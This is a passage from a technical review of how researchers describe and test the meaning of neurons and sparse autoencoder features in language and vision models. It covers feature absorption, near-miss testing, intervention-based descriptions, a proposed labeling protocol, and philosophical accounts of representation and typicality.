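A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the model's state from its first 2,048 features alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If a general feature in the first group does not activate on "short", no later feature can compensate when only that group is used. The other two methods, OrtSAE and C²R, discourage features from having similar directions, and C²R also penalises similar features that divide one concept between them.

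The Matryoshka design seems to lose little accuracy. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, it explained 70% of the variance in the model's state, compared with 72% for the standard SAE. Jin and colleagues prefer their own method because it loses no accuracy.

Matryoshka SAEs may have another drawback, however. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with too few features mixes concepts that tend to occur together into a single feature. The first group of features in a Matryoshka SAE acts as a very small SAE, so it mixes concepts more. Adjusting how much each group counts in training gave a better balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

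*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by letting a specific feature activate only when the general feature above it is active. This prevents the general feature from failing entirely to respond to an input that activates one of its assigned specific features. But the paper's examples show that unrelated features can also activate together. One feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active whenever another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat".

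Less absorption doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, like the other types, became less sensitive as they grew. Absorption may therefore be only one cause of misses, or the first-letter test may be a poor guide to other concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts, which should help to determine which explanation is right.

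### A miss or a narrower concept?

One could object that feature 6510 represents "starts with S, except for 'short'", so it doesn't miss anything, and the only mistake was to call it "starts with S". This objection is hard to refute in general, because any miss disappears if the description is narrow enough.

Sometimes the narrower description is clearly right. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". Someone who named the first feature "starts with L" would count every word with a capital "L" as a miss, even though the name was wrong, not the feature. The corrected name is short and correctly predicts how the feature will respond to untested words. Adding "except for 'short'" to a description only records a known failure and doesn't help predict which other words the feature will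 miss.

A researcher could therefore show someone a mix of texts that activate the feature and similar texts that don't, ask for a rule that separates them, and test the rule on new texts. If the harmful-request feature never activated on requests framed as fiction, for example, "harmful requests outside fiction" would be a better description. The people in Tian and colleagues' check judged one text at a time and didn't know which ones had failed to activate the feature, so they could easily have overlooked a subtle difference. Tian and colleagues do suggest using their generated texts to study where a feature's boundary lies.

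When a feature misses an input, the feature may be failing to capture the concept, or the language model itself may not recognise it. Gemma can give the first letter of "short", so the concept is present in the model and feature 6510 fails to capture it. For the 40 harmful requests, a researcher could check whether the chatbot refuses them, or whether a probe trained on labelled requests detects harm in its internal state. If the chatbot doesn't refuse and the probe doesn't detect harm, the model may not recognise those requests as harmful, and the feature may accurately reflect that. The company's detector would still fail on them, but a better SAE wouldn't fix it.

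Training another SAE on the same model provides a third kind of evidence. Bussmann and colleagues did this with a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature activated on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. The language model hadn't changed, so the gap came from the SAE. A gap that appeared at the same inputs in SAEs of many sizes would more likely reflect a real boundary in the model.

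Someone who only needs a detector may not have to find out which similar inputs a unit misses, because a probe trained on labelled examples may work better. In their 2024 study, Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE's first-letter features did as well on average as probes trained on labelled words that did and did not start with each letter.

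## Do other kinds of evidence give better descriptions?

If a description of a unit is right, the unit should activate on inputs that fit the description and on no others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the best-rated 0.6% of the whole set, and found that even these descriptions were often wrong.

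### The best-rated neurons

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote a sentence containing each one. Sensitivity, the share of these sentences that activated the neuron, averaged only 64%. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description fitted it. Coverage, the share of activating text that fitted the description, was 50%. That figure depends partly on the mix of sentences in the test, so coverage on ordinary text could be higher or lower. Bad test sentences can't explain much of the failure, because over 95% were valid when the researchers checked by hand.

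| Description | Fits, and the neuron activates | Fits, but the neuron is inactive | Doesn't fit, but the neuron activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence with "revamp" |
| Colour words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence with "doorknob" |

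The descriptions did contain some information. A score combining sensitivity and coverage averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. But among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

The simulation score came from only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, five random passages have only a 0.5% chance of including one that could expose the error.

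They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", then replaced the neuron's value with its value on a different prompt. If the neuron carries information about the year, the model should now respond as it would to the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons affect the answers in this way.

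That doesn't prove the descriptions wrong about which inputs activate the neurons. If the model spreads information about years over many neurons, changing one of them will make little difference, whatever it responds to. Another of their results suggests that the information is spread out in this way. A simple classifier that combined 16 neurons with similar descriptions scored 0.73 at separating inputs that fitted the descriptions from inputs that didn't, and one that combined 16 random neurons still scored 0.69.

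### Top examples or the whole range?

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples for more than 500 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B normally wrote each description from 40 passages. These were the feature's top activations, a random sample of its activations, or an equal number from each decile of activation strength. A judge then used the description to classify 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones.

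| Passages shown to the describing model | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) | Embedding (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from ten bands | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score, which measures how much closer in meaning the description is to activating passages than to inactive ones, is slightly higher with top examples. The other two scores are slightly higher with examples from the whole range. Scores vary much more between features; with top examples, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.62 to 0.82.

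The medians are close partly because descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations. All descriptions did worse on weaker activations, and those from top examples declined the most.

Which kind is better therefore depends on how common activating passages are. Suppose a narrow description accepts 60% of activating passages and 5% of inactive ones, while a broad one accepts 75% and 15%. When half of the passages activate the feature, as in this test, the broad description is right 80% of the time and the narrow one 77.5%. But in a million ordinary passages, perhaps 1,000 activate the feature. The narrow description then accepts about 50,000 inactive passages and the broad one about 150,000, so the narrow one has more than twice the precision (1.2% of the passages it accepts activate the feature, compared with 0.5% for the broad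 one).

Two of the paper's examples show how much the choice of passages can affect the description of a single feature. For one feature, the top passages led to a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, so the feature seems to respond partly to spelling. The broader description raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top passages led to a description about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. Random activations led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

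People who described 100 features from the same passages did about as well as Llama, with median scores of 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. This suggests that the evidence limits a description at least as much as the reader's skill does, so a more careful reader wouldn't necessarily write a better one.

### Errors that the usual tests miss

If researchers had tested the "buffer" description only on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, it would have looked excellent, because it was written to fit those passages.

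A description can also be too broad, and even a test on the whole range of activation strengths can miss this. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for Gao and colleagues' feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop", but it fits the activating passages at every strength. If one passage in 200 contains "stop", 100 random inactive passages will include none about 60% of the time. If they do include one, the description's wrong prediction lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point in a test with 200 passages.

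Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions. For example, if another feature activates on "stop" in general, a tester needs the passages that activate it but not the "don't stop" feature.

### Near misses

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used near misses of this kind to test descriptions of SAE features in eight language models. For each feature, the test included up to 50 passages on which that feature was inactive but another with a similar direction was active. The score is the probability that a judge ranks an activating passage above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

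When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions, the average score for randomly chosen features was 0.79 with ordinary inactive passages and 0.68 with near misses. When Mistral-Small-24B wrote them, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68. Near misses therefore removed about a third of the judge's advantage over guessing. The describing models were given passages from every quarter of the activation range as well as top examples, but their descriptions still weren't precise enough.

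Some of these failures may come from the feature rather than the description. With feature absorption, for instance, a passage with "short" can count as a near miss for the S feature even though it fits the description. A low score on near misses shows that the description doesn't predict the feature's activation, but someone has to read the passages to find out why.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for doing some of this reading. The tool shows passages from two similar features side by side, drawn from four bands of activation strength. If the reader can't find a meaningful difference between the features, they mark the split as incoherent. A better description of either feature won't help then, because the SAE has divided one concept arbitrarily. For the remaining features, the reader decides whether the description misses a pattern in the wording, misses one in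 the context, or fails because the passages have no pattern.

The eight-model study used near misses only to test descriptions, so it can't show whether near misses also help someone write a description. A study of vision models provides better evidence on this.

### Inactive images beside active ones

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model several kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The photographs in each pair looked alike overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. They ran eight tests, using four sets of photographs and two vision models. Each test covered 1,000 SAE features, with five pairs per feature.

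The judge was right 66.8% of the time on average with only high-activation images as evidence. Adding images with the lowest activations raised the average to 71.7% and improved accuracy in all eight tests.

Inactive photographs helped most in the two sets of bird photographs and the set of car photographs, by 3.9 to 6.9 percentage points. In ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, the gain was only about two points. This may be because an inactive photograph in a bird collection still shows a bird, so it can rule out descriptions such as "bird" or "bird on a branch". An inactive photograph from ImageNet might show a teapot, which rules out very little.

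The tests provide less evidence about weak activations. One photograph in each pair had to activate the feature above the 85th percentile, and the other had to activate it less than 15% as strongly. A description could pass by separating strong activations from weak ones, even if it was wrong about what the weak ones have in common.

Inactive examples are even more important for a unit that responds to an absence. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines neurons that activate when a concept is absent. Such a neuron needs a source of activation that is nearly always present, such as a constant in its formula, and the concept cancels that activation. For example, if the activation is ReLU(3 − 2s), where s is the strength of the concept, an image without the concept gives 3 and an image with the concept at strength 2 gives 0. The top examples share only the absence of the concept, and a reader would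 have to see some inactive images to notice it.

### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

Researchers can also contrast good and bad descriptions instead of active and inactive inputs. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. The model wrote several descriptions of each feature, and a second model wrote texts to match each description. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the description whose texts activated the feature most over one that sounded plausible but whose texts activated it less.

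In six tests on three language models, text written from these descriptions activated the intended feature more often than text written from the best set of descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features. The averages were 49% and 43%.

However, the reward depends only on the single highest activation that a description produces, so a description can succeed by covering just one part of what activates the feature. One of the trained model's descriptions mentions the programming language Dart and a particular file in its Flutter library. A text written from this description reached an activation of 135.5, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6. This is good evidence that the description identifies something that activates the feature strongly, but it shows nothing about the feature's weaker activations. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found a similar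 trade-off with their generated texts.

### What a unit does to the output

All the evidence so far concerns which inputs activate a unit. A unit can also affect what the model does next, and that effect may be hard to guess from those inputs.

An SAE feature has separate directions for the two. Its activation, a, depends on the direction w. When the SAE rebuilds the model's state, it multiplies a by a second direction, d, and adds the result. Each token the model might produce also has a direction, u. If the model used the state immediately to choose its next token, the feature would change that token's score by

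a × (u·d)

With an activation of 5 and u·d = 0.3, the score rises by 1.5, which makes the token about 4.5 times as likely relative to tokens the feature doesn't affect. This calculation ignores the effects of later layers, so it is most useful for features near the end of the model. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the describing model this kind of information along with strongly activating text. It also forbids vague labels like "medical stuff", preferring ones like "medical symptom description".

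A feature that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B shows why describing features by their effect on the output can help. Raising this feature's activation makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme, but they are ones where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Describing their content would mean working out everything that makes such a word likely, while the effect on the output can be described in one word.

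To describe features by their effects, Paulo and colleagues cut off ten activating passages at the first token where the feature was active. They raised the feature's activation there and listed the tokens whose probability rose most. A small language model read the lists and wrote a description, z. To test it, they had the model continue 30 other passages, both with and without the change, and calculated

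S = average log P(z | changed text) − average log P(z | ordinary text)

where P is the probability that another language model gives to the description after reading the text. If the description becomes e times as likely, for instance, S is 1.

They compared features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changed the model's predictions. Otherwise, a strong enough intervention could make any feature look easy to describe, because the model would produce the same few tokens every time.

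SAE features scored higher than random directions, and features scored higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions shuffled between features. In the layer the paper shows in most detail, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem uninterpretable from their inputs have an understandable effect on the output. But the correlation was weak, and most effects in early layers were hard to describe, so this method can't replace input examples.

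### Combining descriptions of inputs and outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions by how well they capture the inputs that activate a feature and how well they capture the feature's effects on the output. They compared the usual method, based on top-activating examples, with two methods based on outputs. Combinations of all three consistently did best on both tests.

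Descriptions from outputs were often more abstract versions of those from inputs. In some cases neither was complete, so understanding the feature required both.

The results from He and colleagues suggest that knowledge about inputs and knowledge about outputs are different kinds of knowledge. Across their six tests, Neuronpedia's standard descriptions averaged 57% on the input test and 59% on the output test. Descriptions by GPT-5, a much stronger model, averaged 71% and 62%. GPT-5 got much more information about inputs from Neuronpedia's evidence, but little more about outputs. The trained model, which receives the direction d instead of any text, averaged 74% on the input test and 67% on the output test.

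The size of a feature's effect is a poor guide to whether it represents anything. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked GPT-2's SAE features by how much removing each one harmed the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. This is probably because several features together reconstruct one very large component of the model's state. Suppose two features add p + q and p − q, where p is part of that component. Together they add 2p, because the q parts cancel. Removing one feature leaves the other's q part uncancelled, which can harm the model even if q has nothing to do with the text.

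Descriptions of these damaging features were also poor. In GPT-2, Qwen's descriptions of them scored 0.47 on ordinary inactive passages, slightly below chance, while descriptions of random features scored 0.75. To support a description, an intervention therefore needs to have the predicted effect, such as more words about reputation, not just a large effect.

### Making the change visible

With vision models, researchers can turn a changed internal state back into an image. Gu and colleagues used a separate network that reconstructs images from a vision model's states. They multiplied a feature's activation by some number γ in the patches of the image where it was strongest, which changes the state x to

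x + (γ − 1)·a·d

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to 4 quadruples it. The rest of the state stays the same, so differences between the reconstructed images should show what the feature adds.

The images that most strongly activated one bird feature showed pale tail feathers. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, its position, how prominent it was, or whether the bird was flying. Raising the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which supports the colour interpretation.

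When the judge already had high and low images, adding the reconstructions raised its average accuracy in the eight tests from 71.7% to 72.7%, a much smaller gain than the low images produced. In a smaller comparison with 200 features and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs, the judge received either the images or a one-sentence description that a language model had written from them.

| Evidence | Accuracy with the images | Accuracy with a description |
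|---|---|---|
| High-activation images | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| High-activation images and reconstructions | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| High- and low-activation images | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| All three | 72.9% | 67.1% |

The reconstructions helped the judge when it could see them, but they didn't improve the written descriptions once the low images were included. One sentence may be too short to hold the extra detail. If so, researchers should publish a few contrasting examples with every description.

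The reconstructions are also imperfect evidence. Gu and colleagues put the new images back through the vision model to check whether the feature had changed as intended. The kind of feature used in these tests moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Features that summarise a whole image moved in the right direction 87.0% of the time, but the researchers had to change a combination of patch features to move them. An individual reconstruction can therefore show a change that has little to do with the feature.

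### A protocol for one feature

A researcher who needs a reliable description of one feature can combine these methods. The sample sizes below are suggestions based on the studies above, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the researcher does | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Records the feature's activations in two different text collections, ignoring the start-of-text marker | A theme that appears in only one collection |
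| 2. Describe | Writes one description from the 20 strongest passages and another from 40 spread over the whole range | A description that fits only strong activations |
| 3. Contrast | Adds 20 inactive passages with the same key words and 20 on which similar features activate, then revises the description | A description that is too broad, or an arbitrary split between features |
| 4. Write | Writes 20 texts that fit the description and 20 that break it in one respect, and runs the model on them | Inputs the feature misses, and properties that only accompany the one it responds to |
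| 5. Intervene | Raises the feature on ten passages, removes it on ten others, and lists the tokens whose probability changes most | An effect on the output that the inputs don't reveal |
| 6. Test | Scores the final description on new passages: 50 from each quarter of the activation range, 100 random inactive ones and 100 near misses | How often the description is too narrow or too broad |

Suppose nobody had described the "don't stop" feature. Both descriptions in step 2 might be "the word 'stop'", and their agreement would make the label look reliable. In step 3, the researcher would see that the feature is inactive on "bus stop" and "stop the car", and might change the description to "'stop' after a negative". In step 4, the researcher would test the new description with "never stop" and "refused to stop". If the feature activated on neither, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" would be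 a better description. A text with "don't quit" would show whether the word "stop" itself matters. Each text should have a sentence or so before the key phrase, because features sometimes fail to activate on a word that comes too early.

If step 5 shows that the feature makes particular continuations more likely, that effect should go in a separate sentence, because detecting "don't stop" and steering the model require different information.

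The researcher should keep the results of step 6 separate, because an overall accuracy of 80% could mean that the description misses the weakest quarter of activations or that it accepts most near misses. With 50 passages per quarter, the accuracy for each quarter has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Paulo and colleagues could use as few as ten passages per band because they averaged over hundreds of features, but for one feature, ten passages would leave a margin of about 30 points. Since scores can change from one draw of examples to the next, the researcher should also repeat the test with new passages.

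One run of the protocol needs 260 passages that activate the feature. In the 131,000-feature SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, 30% of the features in an average layer activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, so running the protocol on them would require a larger collection of text.

The language-model costs are small. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, using detection to test a description on 100 passages costs about $0.006 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Two rounds of step 6, with 400 passages each, would cost about five cents, or about 44 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researcher's time costs more, since reading the passages and writing the new texts could easily take an hour or two.

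For a million features, even the automated test in step 6 would cost about $47,000, compared with $200 for writing one description of each. A researcher labeling a whole SAE could run the first two steps on every feature and the remaining steps only on features that someone plans to rely on, such as one that triggers a safety warning.

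## Is a unit's activation more like typicality or category membership?

Even if a description passed every step of that protocol, we still wouldn't know what the size of an activation means. If a bird feature has an activation of 8 on one passage and 2 on another, the difference could be one of typicality, like that between a robin and a penguin, or one of category membership, like that between a bird and a bat. The formula for a unit suggests that neither comparison is quite right. An activation measures how far an input lies along a direction, and the inputs furthest along it are extreme cases, which aren't necessarily typical.

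### Extremes and averages

Suppose dogs differ only in size, which runs from 1 to 9 in steps of one, with an average of 5. A horse has a size of 20. A unit with w = 1 and b = −0.5 has an activation of x − 0.5 on an animal of size x. In a prototype model with c = 0.5, the same animal's similarity to the average dog is exp(−0.5·|x − 5|).

| Animal | Unit's activation | Similarity to the average dog |
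|---|---|---|
| Dog of size 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Dog of size 3 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| Dog of size 5 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| Dog of size 7 | 6.5 | 0.37 |
| Dog of size 9 | 8.5 | 0.14 |
| Horse of size 20 | 19.5 | 0.0006 |

The unit ranks the dog of size 9 first, while the prototype model ranks the dog of size 5 first. Among the nine dogs, the correlation between activation and similarity is exactly zero, because the largest and smallest dogs are equally atypical but have the highest and lowest activations. If the collection also contains horses, they fill the top of the unit's ranking, even though the unit is active on every dog.

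Top examples of this kind are more like the best members of a goal-derived category, such as celery among diet foods, than like typical members of an ordinary category, such as robins among birds. They can also exaggerate a category's distinctive features, as caricatures do. For example, a direction that separates dogs from cats activates most strongly for the least catlike dog, which may not be a typical dog.

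The extremes in the table are unrepresentative because a dog can be too big to be typical, but an item can't have too much of an attribute that is either present or absent. Rosch and Mervis's attribute score is a weighted sum of such attributes, w·x, where x is a list of ones and zeros and w holds the attributes' weights. An item with all the attributes lies furthest along w and is also the most typical. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines a category's most typical members as the extreme points along its axis.

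The two rankings can also agree when attributes vary continuously. The squared distance between a state x and a prototype p is

|x − p|² = |x|² + |p|² − 2p·x

If every state x has the same length, its distance from p depends only on p·x, so the state with the highest p·x is the closest to p. A unit whose direction w points at a category's average would then rank inputs by typicality. This fails when some states are much longer than others, as happens at the start-of-text marker, or when w points away from neighbouring categories instead of at the average.

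### People's ratings and networks' scores

In an early study, *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) had 30 people rate the typicality of 16 photographs in each of eight categories, including bananas, teapots and table lamps. They compared the average ratings with the scores that three image classifiers gave each photograph for its category. Each score is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below, so it has the form w·x.

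The scores had average rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 with the ratings, although nobody had trained the networks to predict typicality. Ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.92, while scores from an older computer-vision method correlated with the ratings at only 0.28. When Lake and colleagues converted the networks' scores to probabilities and averaged the three networks, the correlation was 0.71, ranging from 0.28 for teapots to 0.85 for coffee mugs.

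For two of the networks, they also built a prototype of each category by averaging the top layer's states over 1,300 training images. They then measured how closely each new photograph's state matched the prototype's direction. This measure's correlation with people's ratings was 0.67 for both networks, about the same as for the class scores. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the class scores measure closeness to a centre or position along an axis. Sixteen photographs of clear, single objects may not include anything like the oversized dog, whereas a search through a million images might.

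The images the networks scored highest also differed from people's ideals. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, but one network scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. It also scored decorative cushions above bed pillows, perhaps because its training images included few bed pillows. So even if a unit's top examples are extreme in the way ideals are, people may not consider them ideal.

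But these scores also come from output units, and the activation of a hidden neuron or an SAE feature could track typicality much less closely.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) clustered more than 40 models' internal vectors for 1,049 items from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, then compared the clusters with the human categories. Agreement in each model's best layer averaged about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

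The study measured typicality as the cosine between the vector for an item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category name, "bird". At the models' input layers, this cosine's correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlations were generally even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best, possibly because a layer that places all birds close together leaves little variation to distinguish a robin from a penguin.

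This suggests that the models' internal states reflect membership better than typicality. But people use the word "bird" in many other ways, so its vector may not lie at the centre of the vectors for kinds of bird. A different direction could still track typicality well, even if the correlation with the word's vector is low.

Language models' output is somewhat sensitive to typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences of the form "a robin is a type of bird", using Italian categories and examples that people had produced for them. The models identified the more typical example more accurately when the difference in typicality was large. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models generating word associations mostly gave words that many people also give, though that is a different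 sense of "typical". So a model can have information about typicality even if no single unit's activation measures it.

### Where a unit's edge lies

Researchers could count an input as a member of the category if the unit's activation is above zero, above a threshold they choose, or high enough to affect later layers.

Zero looks like the natural cutoff for membership when the unit is an SAE feature. But as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a unit of the form ReLU(w·x + b) is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, however far away, and few categories have that shape. In the dog example, the unit is active on every animal larger than 0.5, including horses.

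Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider the region where several units are active together. Suppose a second unit has an activation of 9.5 − x, so it is active on every animal smaller than 9.5. The first unit's top example is a horse and the second's is the smallest animal in the collection, but the two are active together only on animals between 0.5 and 9.5, which in this collection are the dogs. The smaller of the two activations is highest at a size of 5, so the pair also identifies the average dog, which neither unit's top examples would show.

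Combining units helped in their experiments too. They measured this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 when both are perfect. An input was classified as a member of the concept if it activated all the chosen units. Precision is the share of those inputs that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's members that activate all the units. For an artificial concept surrounded by other concepts, the score rose from 0.41 with one unit to 0.89 with seven. For photographs of a fish called the tench, it rose from 0.45 to 0.77 with five units. Adding units doesn't always help, because each added unit can exclude members as well as non-members.

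A region of this kind must also include every point on a straight line between any two of its points. In the earlier example, an exemplar model can include category A's instances at 4 and 12 while leaving out category B's at 8, but no combination of these units can.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they considered the features that responded to at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter, and took the one that was active least often. The tokens that activated this feature closely matched those beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. One such feature for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it represented something like "b near the start". That feature has a definite boundary at zero activation, but the boundary doesn't match the category that people would name.

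In some SAEs, the boundary between active and inactive even depends on what else is in the input. A *Top-K* SAE keeps only the k features with the highest values and sets the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that when a general letter feature was inactive because of absorption, its value before this step was usually still positive, but other features had higher values. The same word might activate the feature in a passage where fewer features have higher values, whereas a penguin is a bird regardless of what else is in the picture.

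A chosen threshold avoids some of these problems and is often what a detector needs. It resembles the threshold in Hampton's model, but Hampton estimates his from people's own yes-or-no answers. A researcher who sets a threshold at 3 to reduce false alarms is making a decision about the detector, and that decision doesn't show how the model being studied divides up its inputs.

A unit's effect on later layers comes closer to showing what the model treats as a case of the concept. Suppose two later neurons respond to the unit's activation, a, one with ReLU(a − 1) and the other with ReLU(2a − 6). The first responds when a is above 1 and the second when a is above 3, so an activation of 2 affects only the first. If the unit also changes the score of an output token in direct proportion to a, that effect has no boundary. A single unit can therefore have several boundaries, each tied to a particular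 use, and its activation alone doesn't reveal any of them.

### What would count as a mistake

We can correct someone who calls a whale a fish because there is a standard for "fish" that doesn't depend on what that person calls one. Similarly, a unit's activation can be wrong only if there is a standard for which inputs should activate it, separate from the inputs that do.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a version of this difficulty, known as the *disjunction problem*. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies it to neural networks. Suppose a unit activates on horses and sometimes on a cow seen at night. It might represent horses and misrepresent the cow as one, or it might represent "a horse or a cow at night" and be correct in both cases. The choice between these interpretations affects which units researchers count as polysemantic, because a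 unit that seems to represent two things may represent only one and sometimes activate in error.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish several views of what a state represents. On the most permissive view, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it reliably varies with. This leaves no room for error, because a unit that responds to cows at night as well as horses carries information about both, so its response to a cow would not count as a mistake. The view also leaves open whether a cell that responds to an edge in an image represents the edge or the boundary of an object, since it carries information about both.

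A response can count as an error once we specify a task. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and a brain area that responds to faces may respond to outlets too. If the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But someone has to specify the task, and Baker and colleagues point out that this approach can't settle disagreements about what the task is.

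A stricter view asks how the system uses the state. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- the pattern carries information about the property
- the system uses that information to perform its task
- the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property

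On this account, a state is incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test that explanation by changing the state to mark "waltzes" as a noun and checking whether the classification improves.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to keep it. If a network almost follows an algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same, misrepresentation is a natural explanation of its wrong answer.

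Another tradition, *teleosemantics*, bases the standard on a state's history. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist as a result of having pumped it. Similarly, a unit might represent horses because training shaped it to detect them, even if it sometimes activates on cows. A well-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, who comes into existence by chance as an exact copy of a person. Swampman has no history, so on this view his brain states would represent nothing, though they would work just as the original's do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that Nicholas Shea's account, which relaxes the requirement for an evolutionary history, helps answer this objection.

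Networks have a clearer training history than most animals do, but that history doesn't settle the question. Harding notes that language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives. SAE features add a complication because the SAE's own training shaped them, and its objective includes nothing specific to horses.

A reader replying to the online dialogue proposed a test that doesn't depend on history. The response to the cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions about what a flashlight would show. For a language model, a researcher could write a passage about a large animal in a dark field and check which continuations the unit makes more likely. If they are about saddles and neighing, the unit is treating the cow as a horse. If they are divided between horses and cows, "a horse or a cow at night" is a better description. Without a check like this, anyone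 could defend a poor description by dismissing every input that doesn't fit as an error.

### Preferred stimuli in the brain

Neuroscientists often name a cell after its *preferred stimulus*, the one that makes it fire most. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, asked which stimulus a cell encodes best. For each stimulus, they calculated how much the cell's response reduces uncertainty about which stimulus was present.

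Which stimuli a cell encodes best depends on noise. When noise was low, a typical cell with a bell-shaped response curve best encoded stimuli 37° to either side of its preferred one, close to where the curve is steepest. With four times as much noise, it best encoded the preferred stimulus itself. The peak of the curve is useful for telling the preferred stimulus from everything else, even in noise, and the slope helps tell similar stimuli apart.

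One of their examples, the wind-sensitive cells of crickets, resembles an artificial unit. Each cell's response to wind direction follows a cosine curve that is cut off at the bottom. A ReLU unit behaves the same way when all states have the same length, because w·x is then proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. Turning from 0° to 10° lowers the cosine by 0.015, whereas turning from 60° to 70° lowers it by 0.158, about ten times as much. At the measured noise level, the cricket cells best encoded directions 67° from the preferred one. When the noise was three times as high, they best encoded the preferred direction itself.

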